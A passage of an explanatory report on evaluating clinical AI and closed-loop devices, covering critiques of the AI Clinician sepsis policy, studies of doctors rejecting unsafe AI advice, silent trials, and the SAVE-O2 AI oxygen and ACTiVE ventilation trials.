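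Gottesman and colleagues also showed that the kind of mortality graph behind the AI Clinician's best-known claim can make a bad policy look good. Suppose doctors give no vasopressor to mild cases, of whom 5% die, a low dose to moderate cases, of whom 20% die, and a high dose to severe cases, of whom 50% die. A graph comparing those doses with a policy that never recommends the drug would show the lowest mortality where doctors "agreed" with the policy, and rising mortality as they departed from it, even though withholding the drug from the severe cases might kill those patients. On the real data, never treating and choosing doses at random both produced much the same curve as the learned policy, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

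The clustering was also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated it with 100 clusters and new random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. That figure may not apply exactly to the AI Clinician, which used 750 clusters. But its developers also chose one model from 500, and a doctor using it would want to know whether the other 499 recommended similar treatments.

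Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, later noticed the same oddity in the AI Clinician paper's own results, where giving no drugs scored higher than what the clinicians had done in most of the 500 models. They also objected to the four-hour steps, which can hide a fall in blood pressure that a vasopressor has already corrected. A program could learn from such a record to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

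Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. This version advised no treatment for one patient during much of a 15-hour period in which the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered, fairly, that a different model, trained on different patients and illustrated with one hand-picked case, was no evidence about theirs. They also agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because the method counted only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors had given. This argument rules out only the crudest form of the bias. The AI Clinician's policy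 would still look too good if patients whose treatment matched it recovered well for reasons missing from the records.

Two of their other defences are weaker than they look. They generated 2.5 million virtual patient histories from their model, and the predicted mortality of 22.5% matched the real figure. But those virtual patients received the doses that doctors had chosen, so the match can't show what different doses would do. They also reported that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which means that at most 5% had chosen it in the other 237.

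In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the mortality graph averages the differences between actual and recommended doses for each patient. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counts as a perfect match. The researchers described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and needed prospective testing.

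### Four hazards and a retrained policy

The developers then studied safety. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and the medical literature to define four decisions that are dangerous in most patients, then counts how often doctors made them in the MIMIC-III records.

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
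|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low pressure in both the arteries and the large veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with adequate blood pressure, high pressure in the large veins and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

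The AI Clinician recommended three of these hazardous decisions less often than doctors had made them. For the third decision in the table, the difference was not statistically significant.

The high rates don't necessarily mean that doctors were careless. Patients whose very low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill otherwise, and their doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients were probably near the end of life, despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed an unusually high blood pressure, for example after bleeding around the brain. The records rarely include the reasons for such decisions, so part of the AI Clinician's apparent advantage may come from counting doctors' good decisions as errors.

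The researchers then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever the records contained one of the hazards. Doctors had made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original policy recommended one at 20,079 and the retrained policy at 18,929. The paper reports this as a 12% reduction from the doctors' count, but the reduction from the original AI Clinician's count is less than 6%. The counts come from the same data used for training.

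The policy was designed to avoid hazardous recommendations but still made almost 19,000 of them. Each hazard is a simple combination of measurements and doses, so a separate check on the output could have blocked every one, like the limits between a fluid controller and its pump. This check wouldn't depend on whether a penalty of 30 points was large enough, but it would also block some justified exceptions and would need something safer to recommend instead.

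Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without seriously harming performance. They estimate the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the clinicians' at 0. If the rewards still ran from −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 that half died. But in the 2018 study, 18.9% of the MIMIC-III patients died within 90 days. Scores this far from the recorded outcomes can't establish how much retraining reduced performance.

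### Unsafe advice at a mock bedside

Doctors decide whether to follow an advisory system's recommendations, so the system's safety depends partly on how they respond to bad advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* showed doctors the AI Clinician's dose suggestions in an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) later studied the question in a physical simulation suite at Imperial for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

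Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. They could examine a mannequin, read a working monitor and a paper chart, and question a nurse, played by a member of the research team. They prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their prescription. For every doctor, four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe, to build some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and a blood pressure that was already high.

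The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. The experiment therefore tested the doctors, and its results don't indicate how often the AI Clinician would give dangerous advice.

The most important question was whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let about 13 through. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

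The paper's abstract gives a more reassuring figure, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. This figure also counts about seven cases in which the doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. The researchers assumed that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected it, but no senior doctor actually gave an opinion. The study does show that unsafe advice made doctors more likely to ask for a second opinion, with requests rising from 40% before they saw any recommendation to 57% after an unsafe one. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones, so a hospital that lets juniors use such a system at night would need a senior who can answer quickly.

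Doctors didn't look at the AI's explanations more when its advice was unsafe, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). The screen showed four kinds of explanation at once, including a ranking of the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more after unsafe advice than after safe advice but didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the study can't show whether doctors would have missed more unsafe advice without them.

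Each doctor was shown two unsafe recommendations, and for one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

### A human check has a failure rate

Developers often describe the clinician as the final safeguard. With the simulation, testers can measure that safeguard's error rates as they would for any other safety component. Clinicians missed 17% of the dangerous advice and blocked 29% of the acceptable advice.

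If a system made 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, to doctors who performed exactly as they did in the study, the doctors would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and let three or four through. They would also stop 284 safe ones. Stopping safe recommendations may not hurt anyone, because the doctor's own dose is often reasonable, but it removes much of whatever benefit the system was supposed to bring.

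The miss rate on a real ward is probably different. The doctors in the study had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of the advice was bad, which gave them good reason to stay alert. A doctor who has seen sensible recommendations for a month may check less carefully. But on a ward, a nurse may also notice a wrong dose soon after it starts. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive care doctors usually set a target and let the nurse adjust the dose, so the study's task was unfamiliar to them.

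A second doctor wouldn't necessarily catch the unsafe recommendations that the first one missed. Both would be reading the same chart and the same screen, and a recommendation plausible enough to convince one is more likely to convince the other. If each missed 17% of unsafe recommendations, the share missed by both would probably be higher than the roughly 3% expected if their errors were independent. A developer who relies on a second opinion should test doctors in pairs.

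Doctors can also improve on bad advice without rejecting it outright. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used written descriptions of complex cases to test a different learned system for sepsis on 228 American critical care physicians. The system had scored better than clinicians overall on past records, but did significantly worse in two kinds of complex case than in other cases.

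A panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they often moved to a neighbouring dose that was better, and a few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

This is more encouraging about the physicians than about the system. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and none of the three ways of presenting the advice improved that rate by a statistically significant amount. After seeing a recommendation, physicians also chose that exact treatment more often, with no significant difference between good and poor advice.

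A less directive display didn't make physicians more careful either. When the system listed only treatments to avoid, the optimal rate was 42.9%, significantly lower than with a single recommendation, and they avoided some good treatments because they were on the list. The rate of human error therefore depends on the display as well as the users, so developers would need to measure it again after redesigning the screen.

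### Silent trials

A trial in silent mode, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, comes after testing on old records and before the system gives live advice. The AI Clinician's history suggests what such a trial might reveal.

Missing data is one likely problem. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that many hospitals in the second database had recorded prescriptions but not the actual infusion pump rates. Norepinephrine prescriptions appeared under more than 10,000 different free-text labels. The researchers could exclude hospitals with unusable records from a study, but a live system in one of those hospitals might have no data on the dose the patient was already receiving.

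The 2018 model used some laboratory results from times when a doctor would still have been waiting for them. A silent trial would show how the recommendations change when those results arrive late. A silent trial can also detect drift, which is a difference between current patients or practices and those in the training data. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012 and might behave differently in London a decade or more later.

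As with a controller, silent mode can't show what a different dose would have done to the patient. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure an early result linked to the outcome that matters. For sepsis, this might be blood pressure or lactate a few hours later, but these would still reflect the doctor's dose. A silent trial also can't measure how often doctors miss unsafe advice, because they never see the AI's advice.

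*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials, but an international group called Project CANAIRI is now writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like these trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### How far the AI Clinician had progressed by 2026

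The AI Clinician has had a test of this kind, called XP1. Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* gives the plan, which was to run the system in shadow mode in two NHS trusts and then show clinicians its recommendations to see whether they found the system acceptable. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the next study's registration, the XP1 investigators showed batches of de-identified patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. This let them check the system's safety on data from recent British patients and develop a connection to live hospital records. But a doctor reviewing a batch off duty has no patient waiting, so the exercise could easily miss a recommendation that would have arrived too late to use.

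The usual next step is a small live study in which staff see the advice. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from such a study, including errors and harms, how often users agreed with the system, and any changes made to the system during the study. The guideline sets no minimum standard for the system's performance, so a study could follow it fully and still find the system unsafe.

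XP2 was to take the AI Clinician to this stage by running it in real time on dedicated computers beside patients in four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. The registration describes this in the future tense and doesn't establish that it happened. DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists even XP1's status as unknown. In February 2025, the simulation paper described systems of this kind as not yet deployed in clinical practice. Eight years after the original paper, the last stage these accounts confirm is shadow mode, which is still restricted use.

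## Automatic oxygen control in a supervised hospital trial

In the SAVE-O2 AI trial, a closed-loop controller from Denmark, the O2matic PRO100, changed patients' treatment directly, unlike the AI Clinician in shadow mode. It adjusted their oxygen for up to three days without waiting for a nurse, which makes the trial an example of semi-restricted use. Despite the "AI" in the trial's name, the controller appears to follow fixed rules. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the trial's results in August 2026.

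### Permission to test an unapproved device

US law generally bars companies from supplying a device like this one for use on patients until the FDA has cleared or approved it. An investigational device exemption allows it to be supplied for a particular study. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study first. Participants have to give informed consent, and the sponsor has to monitor the study and report serious unexpected harms. The FDA weighs the risk to participants against the likely benefits and the knowledge the study should produce, so its permission doesn't mean the device works.

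Kelley (2026) names IDTS Medical as sponsor of the exemption in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, a news release from the lead investigators' university. The manufacturer, O2matic, announced in May 2024 that the FDA's final letter set no conditions. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the study in *G230325-NCT06374225* as Category A, which is for experimental devices whose basic safety and effectiveness are still in question.

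The same device already had the CE mark, which allows a company to sell it in Europe. NICE's *O2matic PRO 100 for optimising oxygen treatment in respiratory conditions* (2022), a briefing from the body that advises England's health service on new technology, found only three small studies of it, all Danish. In the only one that compared automatic with manual control in hospital patients, 19 people with COPD were in their target range 85.1% of the time with the device and 46.6% without it. Two of that study's authors had co-invented the technology. SAVE-O2 AI was more independent, since the US Defense Health Agency paid for most of it and the researchers rented the devices.

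### From saturation to oxygen flow

The PRO100 reads a pulse oximeter, a fingertip sensor that uses light to estimate blood oxygen saturation. The device averages the last 15 seconds of readings and sets the oxygen flow between 0 and 15 litres a minute. *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance* tested it on COPD patients with a target saturation of 90–94%. Every second, the device adjusted the flow, raising it when the average fell below 90% and lowering it when the average rose above 91%. This kept patients near the bottom of the range, where they need the least oxygen.

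The programmed range for oxygen saturation in SAVE-O2 AI was 92–94%. According to epocrates' *AI titration cut hospital oxygen overshoot by two-thirds* (2026), a summary for doctors, the device used the lowest oxygen flow that held saturation at 93%.

Averaging protects against brief errors. If the oximeter supplies one reading a second and the patient is steady at 93%, a single false reading of 60% lowers the average by about two points for 15 seconds. The average still responds quickly to real changes. If saturation drops suddenly to 87%, the average falls below 92% within three seconds. But averaging does not correct a reading that stays wrong for several minutes.

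None of the published descriptions of O2matic mentions machine learning. *Products, Performance, and Technological Development of Ambulatory Oxygen Therapy Devices*, a 2026 review, describes O2matic's one-second adjustments separately from another manufacturer's oxygen concentrator, which uses machine learning. The trial's full title is "Strategy to Avoid Excessive Oxygen Using an Autonomous Oxygen Titration Intervention", so "AI" seems to stand for "Autonomous" and "Intervention". Headlines from the university and epocrates still call the system AI. The published descriptions do not give O2matic's complete algorithm, so it may have a learned component, but the trial is not good evidence about learned controllers.

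The result also comes from one version of the software. NICE reports that the company updates the algorithm every year in response to customers' comments.

### Limits on entry, time and flow

Patients could enter only if they were receiving 1–10 litres of oxygen a minute. The upper limit left the device at least 5 litres a minute to add before reaching its maximum. The trial also excluded anyone whose doctors expected to stop oxygen or move to stronger breathing support very soon. An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews (2026) reports that researchers screened 2,663 patients and randomised 303. Of those they turned away, 1,455 were about to come off oxygen and 252 were about to need more support.

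Other exclusions dealt with the sensor. Syfrah's *NCT06374225* (2024), a copy of the trial's registration, lists patients with an unstable saturation signal and those with carbon monoxide poisoning. An ordinary oximeter reads haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide much like haemoglobin carrying oxygen, so the controller would receive a healthy saturation reading and turn down the oxygen of someone who was suffocating.

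Automatic control ended after 72 hours, on discharge, or after 12 hours of breathing room air. It also ended if a patient needed more than 15 litres of oxygen a minute, high-flow oxygen or a ventilator. Staff then took over with ordinary care. Of the 300 patients in the analysis, 143 completed the full 72 hours. Most of the others stopped early because they had recovered enough to come off oxygen or go home.

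Every patient wore a second oximeter, usually on the opposite hand. It belonged to the hospital and came from a different manufacturer. The PRO100's alarm sounded only in the patient's room, whereas the hospital's oximeter was connected to central monitoring. If the PRO100's sensor stuck at 95% while the patient's oxygen saturation was really 85%, the controller would lower the oxygen without sounding an alarm, but the hospital's monitor could still alert the staff.

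In the control group, nurses and respiratory therapists adjusted the oxygen by hand while the PRO100 ran in observation mode, recording saturation without changing the flow. This resembles a silent trial, but its main use here was to give both groups the same pair of sensors so that the researchers could compare the groups on either one.

### The safety review

An independent board reviewed the data after about 150 patients. It tested whether the automatic group was spending more time with low saturation, using a threshold that the data would cross only 1% of the time if the device made no difference. The board recommended continuing without changes. The trial had no rule for stopping early if the device looked successful, so good results that occurred by chance in the first half could not end it.

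The review had two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, it took place on 20 July 2025, more than 14 months into a trial of about 18 months, when a large share of the patients had already taken part. That timing may be acceptable for a low-flow oxygen device with a record of use in Europe, but a new vasopressor controller would need a review after the first few patients. Second, the formal test covered only the risk of too little oxygen, while the trial's most revealing fault gave a patient too much.

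Critical Care Reviews also found that the statistical plan is dated a month after the review, although the researchers had said in the protocol that they would finish it beforehand. The plan replaced the simple test in the protocol with a more elaborate model. The main result is too large for these problems to matter much, but they are a reason for caution about the smaller results.

### Most of the gain was less excess oxygen

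| Outcome | Automatic (152 patients) | Manual (148 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 90–96% saturation | 85% | 63% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Median oxygen used per day | 2,310 litres | 2,990 litres |
| Respiratory failure by day 28 | 14 (9%) | 11 (7%) |
| Deaths in hospital by day 28 | 4 (2.6%) | 5 (3.4%) |

The device increased time in the target range by 21 percentage points, or about five hours a day, after adjustment for hospital and reason for admission. Without adjustment, patients on the device spent nearly five fewer hours a day with oxygen saturation above 96%, but only about 23 fewer minutes below 88%. The difference in total oxygen use could have been due to chance.

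It is unclear how much patients benefit from the extra hours in the target range. Epocrates cites trials in which acutely ill adults were less likely to survive when doctors aimed for higher saturation, and advises treating time above the target as a failure. Critical Care Reviews cites three large trials in which giving ventilated patients less oxygen didn't reduce deaths. Neither set of trials shows what happens to a ward patient whose saturation drifts up to 97% between checks.

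The staff in the control group also hit the target more often than usual, 63% of the time compared with 40–50% in earlier trials. The researchers reminded them of the target at least once a day, so the device might have a larger advantage on a ward without reminders. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, a 2024 review, also found that such devices increase time in range, though by amounts that varied widely between studies.

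A single target may have been wrong for some patients. *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*, a set of conference slides by Douin, the trial's lead author, lists 128 of the 300 patients as having chronic lung disease. For those who needed the lower COPD target of 88–92%, a controller that held saturation at exactly 93% would give too much oxygen even when working as designed. The protocol let clinicians choose another target, but the investigators did not report how often clinicians did so.

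### Why the two sensors disagreed

The benefit was 28 percentage points when measured by the device's own oximeter and 14 by the hospital's. The main analysis used both oximeters, so its figure of 21 is halfway between the two.

A controller adjusts oxygen to bring its own sensor's readings into range, even when those readings are wrong. Suppose ten patients each wear the controller's sensor and the hospital's sensor. The two sensors agree in eight patients, and the hospital's reads four points higher in the other two. The controller holds its own reading at 93% in all ten, so it scores 100% by its own sensor. By the hospital's sensor, two patients are at 97%, which is above the range, so the score is 80%.

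Suppose a nurse always keeps the hospital sensor's reading at 93% in ten similar patients. The nurse scores 100% by the hospital's sensor but 80% by the device's, because two of the patients read 89% on the device's sensor. The nurse and the controller are equally good, but each scores 20 points higher than the other when measured by the sensor it used.

Critical Care Reviews treats the hospital's oximeter as the independent check. It was independent of the PRO100, but staff in the control group adjusted oxygen using the hospital's own measurements. The 28-point figure therefore probably overstates the device's advantage, and the 14-point figure may understate it. The device did better on both measures, so a real improvement in control is very likely. The size of that improvement is less certain because the researchers did not check either sensor against saturation measured in arterial blood.

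A developer who tested the PRO100 with only its own sensor would have reported twice the benefit that the hospital's sensor showed. The gap could be far wider with a worse sensor. The Army's neural network for blood pressure was usually wrong in one of its two test pigs, but if a controller had used it, its readings could still have shown nearly perfect control. Tests of closed-loop devices need a measurement that the controller doesn't use, and preferably one that the comparison group doesn't use either.

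A second sensor of the same kind can also share the first one's errors. NICE cites a warning from the UK's medicines and devices regulator that oximeters may overestimate saturation in people with darker skin. A controller would then give them too little oxygen, and a second oximeter could make the same error. About 78% of the trial's patients had medium or dark skin, an unusually high share, and the device increased time in range in the light, medium and dark groups. But those results also came from oximeters, so they can't show whether the patients' true saturation was equally well controlled.

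### The false reading that raised flow to 15 litres

When the PRO100's oximeter began to give a poor signal while one patient was asleep, the controller raised the flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. The researchers changed the protocol to require humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute, since dry gas at high flow irritates the nose.

The change to humidified oxygen was sensible, but it only makes the effects of a false reading less unpleasant. It doesn't make false readings less likely or stop the controller from acting on them. The fallback modes and delivery limits that the FDA recommends would protect patients more directly, though a limit on flow could delay oxygen for a patient who was really getting worse.

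The second oximeter was poorly suited to catching this fault because its low-saturation alarm would stay quiet while a patient received too much oxygen. The same fault could do more harm in a patient who retains carbon dioxide, because the second oximeter would show excellent saturation while carbon dioxide built up.

A bench test with a falsely low signal could have exposed this fault, but testers would still need a trial to find out how often sensors fail this way on sleeping patients.

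### What 300 patients could not show

The trial found no improvement in respiratory failure or survival, but it was much too small to rule one out. The results are consistent with the device cutting the death rate by more than three quarters or raising it nearly fivefold. If the true death rates were the 3.4% and 2.6% seen in the trial, researchers would need about 14,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

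The absence of serious adverse events also does not establish that the device is safe. With only 152 patients in the automatic group, the device could seriously harm as many as 2% of patients and the trial might still have seen no cases. The investigators also recorded an adverse event only if they thought trial procedures might have caused it and it was either serious or unexpected. They counted an ordinary worsening of the patient's breathing as a clinical outcome unless they attributed it to the trial. Two patients in the automatic group had nosebleeds and two had sinus discomfort, compared with none in the control group.

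The most useful figure missing from the trial is how often staff overrode the controller. The researchers had planned to report how consistently staff followed the assigned method but didn't, and Critical Care Reviews found no count of overrides or of time when the device was out of action. Without those numbers, a regulator can't tell how much of the good safety record came from the controller and how much from the people watching it. The university's release first states that the system reduces clinicians' workload, but later says that staff made fewer manual adjustments and that future studies will examine workload.

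The PRO100 was still an investigational device in the United States when the results came out. On 11 August 2026, the University of Maryland School of Medicine described it as approved in Europe, Australia and New Zealand but not by the FDA. Kelley reports that the researchers next plan to test it in emergency transport and in care before patients reach hospital. An ambulance has no central monitoring station that a second oximeter could alert, its patients may get worse quickly, and the device's internal battery lasts three hours at most. Researchers would have to design new safeguards for ambulances, because several that protected patients in the four hospitals would be missing.

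## Fully automatic ventilation, from first patients to a 1,200-patient trial

The O2matic device in the SAVE-O2 AI trial adjusted only the flow of oxygen, for patients who could breathe unaided. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, controls most settings for patients who can't, and can run from the start of ventilation until doctors remove the breathing tube. It follows fixed rules, unlike the learned ventilator policies tested on old records. Hospitals had used it in ordinary care for years before the results of ACTiVE, the first large trial to test whether it helps patients, were published in 2026.

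### Two control loops

Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT-ASV Operator's Manual* (2021) describes one loop that controls the minute volume, the amount of gas the patient breathes in a minute, which determines how fast the lungs clear carbon dioxide. A sensor measures carbon dioxide at the end of each exhaled breath, and the controller uses the second-highest of eight readings to estimate the level in the blood. The controller raises the minute volume if the estimate is too high and reduces it if the estimate is too low, staying within 70–200% of the normal amount for the patient's size. An older Hamilton mode, adaptive support ventilation (ASV), then chooses the size and number of breaths.

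When the patient starts five breaths in a row, the controller switches to following the breathing rate, because fast breathing suggests too little support. It goes back to following carbon dioxide if the level rises more than 3 mmHg above the target range.

The other loop uses a pulse oximeter to control oxygen and PEEP. When saturation is low, the controller can raise the oxygen setting by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds. When saturation is high, it lowers the setting by a twentieth every minute. Going from 40% oxygen to above 60% therefore takes two and a half minutes, and returning to 40% takes eight minutes. PEEP changes by 1 cmH₂O every six minutes. If saturation becomes critically low, the controller immediately switches to 100% oxygen.

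Exhaled carbon dioxide is normally 3–5 mmHg below the level in the blood, but in damaged lungs the gap can be much larger. In one of the manual's examples, the exhaled level is 38 mmHg and the blood level is 60. The controller would keep the exhaled level on target while the blood held far too much carbon dioxide, until a clinician tested the blood and lowered the target by 15 mmHg.

A sudden change is more dangerous. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV) in ICU patients*, warn that shock or a clot in the lungs can lower exhaled carbon dioxide. The controller may then reduce ventilation in a patient who needs more of it. The software they tested gave no alarm until carbon dioxide or minute volume reached its lower limit. A signal-quality check wouldn't catch the problem, because the sensor would be working correctly.

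### Presets, overrides and weaning

The clinician enters the patient's height and sex and can select a preset for a lung or brain condition. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary of the trial written for doctors, gives the settings used.

| Preset | Ventilation | Saturation target | PEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exhaled carbon dioxide 35–45 mmHg | 92–96% | Typically 5 cmH₂O |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe injury to most of the lungs | Minute volume about 120% of normal | 88–94% | Automatic, favouring 8–16 cmH₂O |
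| Chronic hypercapnia, lasting high carbon dioxide, often from COPD | Exhaled carbon dioxide 45–55 mmHg | Not listed | Set by the clinician |
| Brain injury | Exhaled carbon dioxide about 35 mmHg | 95–99% | Set by the clinician |

Choosing the wrong preset gives the controller the wrong target. Carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels, so a patient whose brain injury was not entered into the ventilator could develop dangerous pressure inside the skull even while the ventilator worked as designed.

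Clinicians can take manual control of minute volume, PEEP or oxygen separately, and can set limits on automatic PEEP and a minimum for oxygen. If a sensor gives a poor signal for more than 30 seconds, the affected controller freezes and an alarm sounds. Freezing could be dangerous if the controller had just reduced ventilation, so when the carbon dioxide signal fails, any minute volume below 100% returns to 100%. But losing the oximeter signal disables the emergency increase to 100% oxygen. Hamilton Medical requires staff to also use a separate monitor or blood tests.

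The mode can also wean patients, reducing support until they can breathe alone. With this function on, it gradually lowers the minute volume to 70% once the patient is breathing actively. It can then run a breathing trial, normally after the patient has met a list of conditions for 30 minutes, including needing no more than 40% oxygen. During the trial, it lowers the target to 25% of normal minute volume.

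If an adult starts breathing too fast or too shallowly and doesn't recover within three minutes, the ventilator stops the breathing trial, sounds an alarm and restores the previous settings. Some changes, such as a large rise in carbon dioxide, end the trial immediately. The ventilator also restores the previous settings after a successful trial, because a doctor still has to decide whether to remove the tube. Both weaning functions are off by default, and neither is available with the brain-injury preset.

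### The first patients

In the first tests, patients spent short periods on fully automatic ventilation. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* lists two French trials, with 43 and 50 patients, that compared two hours on INTELLiVENT-ASV with two hours on the older ASV mode.

Arnal and colleagues then used it for whole stays. Between November 2010 and September 2011, they treated 100 patients in Toulon for a total of 392 days, until the breathing tube came out or the patient died. All the controllers were on for 95% of that time. Staff turned off the oxygen and PEEP controllers for a day in seven patients, five of them in shock, because the oximeter signal was poor. They turned off the PEEP controller in three others, one of whom had a collapsed lung, and the oxygen controller in one who was getting too much oxygen.

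They also turned off the ventilation controller in two patients who developed severe acidosis because their exhaled carbon dioxide had become a poor guide to the blood level. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no safety issues occurred. The protocol called for turning the controller off if respiratory acidosis lowered blood pH below 7.20. Among ARDS patients who weren't breathing for themselves, about a quarter of the daily pH readings were 7.15 or lower, though some of that acidity may have had non-respiratory causes.

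The study had no comparison group, and its unit had long experience with ASV. Arnal and colleagues disclose an €8,000 grant from Hamilton Medical for fees and insurance. Arnal began working part-time for the company in 2012, after the patients were treated but before publication. Another author was the company's head of research.

INTELLiVENT-ASV worked less often in a Japanese university hospital where it was the first choice on one type of ventilator. Katayama, Tonai and colleagues reviewed 189 patients treated there from 2016 to 2018 in *Predictive factors for successful INTELLiVENT-ASV® use* (2020). They counted 135 (71%) as successes, meaning the patient stayed on the mode apart from breaks of less than a day. The success rate was 89% among patients with the best oxygen levels and 35% among the 20 with the worst.

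The most common reasons for switching to another mode were strong breathing efforts and breathing out of step with the machine. Some very ill patients try to breathe more than the mode's maximum, which is about 12 litres a minute for someone with a predicted weight of 60 kg. Staff let the machine control PEEP in only 14% of the successful cases, so most were not fully automatic. The Toulon figure of 95% and the Japanese figure of 71% measure different things, but the Japanese study is a better guide to how often doctors will leave the mode on when they are free to choose.

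### The ACTiVE trial

ACTiVE ran in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland from October 2020 to June 2025. Staff randomised patients within an hour of starting ventilation and asked for consent afterwards. In the control group, staff set the ventilator by hand under a strict protocol that required small breaths and checks at least three times a day to see whether the patient could manage with less support.

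The trial randomised 1,514 patients but analysed only 1,201, because researchers had to exclude anyone for whom they didn't obtain written consent within 72 hours. This removed 20% of one group and 21% of the other. If patients who died quickly were more likely to be excluded, the analysis would leave out some of the deaths that matter most for safety.

The main outcome was ventilator-free days by day 28, and anyone who died counted as having zero. The results below combine *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), the trial's report in *JAMA*, with figures from The Bottom Line.

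| Outcome | Automatic (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe hypoxaemia (very low blood oxygen) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Ventilation in the "critical" zone, measured in 13% of patients | 26.9% | 45.0% |

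The difference in ventilator-free days could easily be due to chance. The trial's odds ratio was 0.91, which probably means fewer ventilator-free days with the automatic mode, so the full comparison may have slightly favoured conventional care.

The lower rates of severe hypoxaemia and rescue treatment are encouraging but weak evidence. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes tested. Testing 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 64% of the time. The conventional group also had slightly more patients with sepsis and respiratory failure at the start, which could explain part of the differences. Most of the difference in rescue treatment came from turning patients onto their fronts, and the staff who made that decision knew which group each patient was in.

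The ventilation-quality score has a different problem, which is that it mostly measures whether the controller met its own targets. In the trial's protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) planned to classify each breath as optimal, acceptable or critical from its size, its pressure, the exhaled carbon dioxide and the oxygen saturation. The controller adjusts ventilation to keep the last two on target. SAVE-O2 AI had a similar problem because it scored the controller with the controller's own sensor. The ventilation-quality recordings also covered only about 156 patients, in centres with the right equipment.

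*Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients* reports results from INTELLiPOWER, a smaller trial in which each patient spent three hours on each kind of ventilation. The automatic mode reduced mechanical power (the energy delivered to the lungs each minute) in patients who weren't breathing for themselves, but not in the group as a whole.

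### Why "no difference" doesn't prove equal safety

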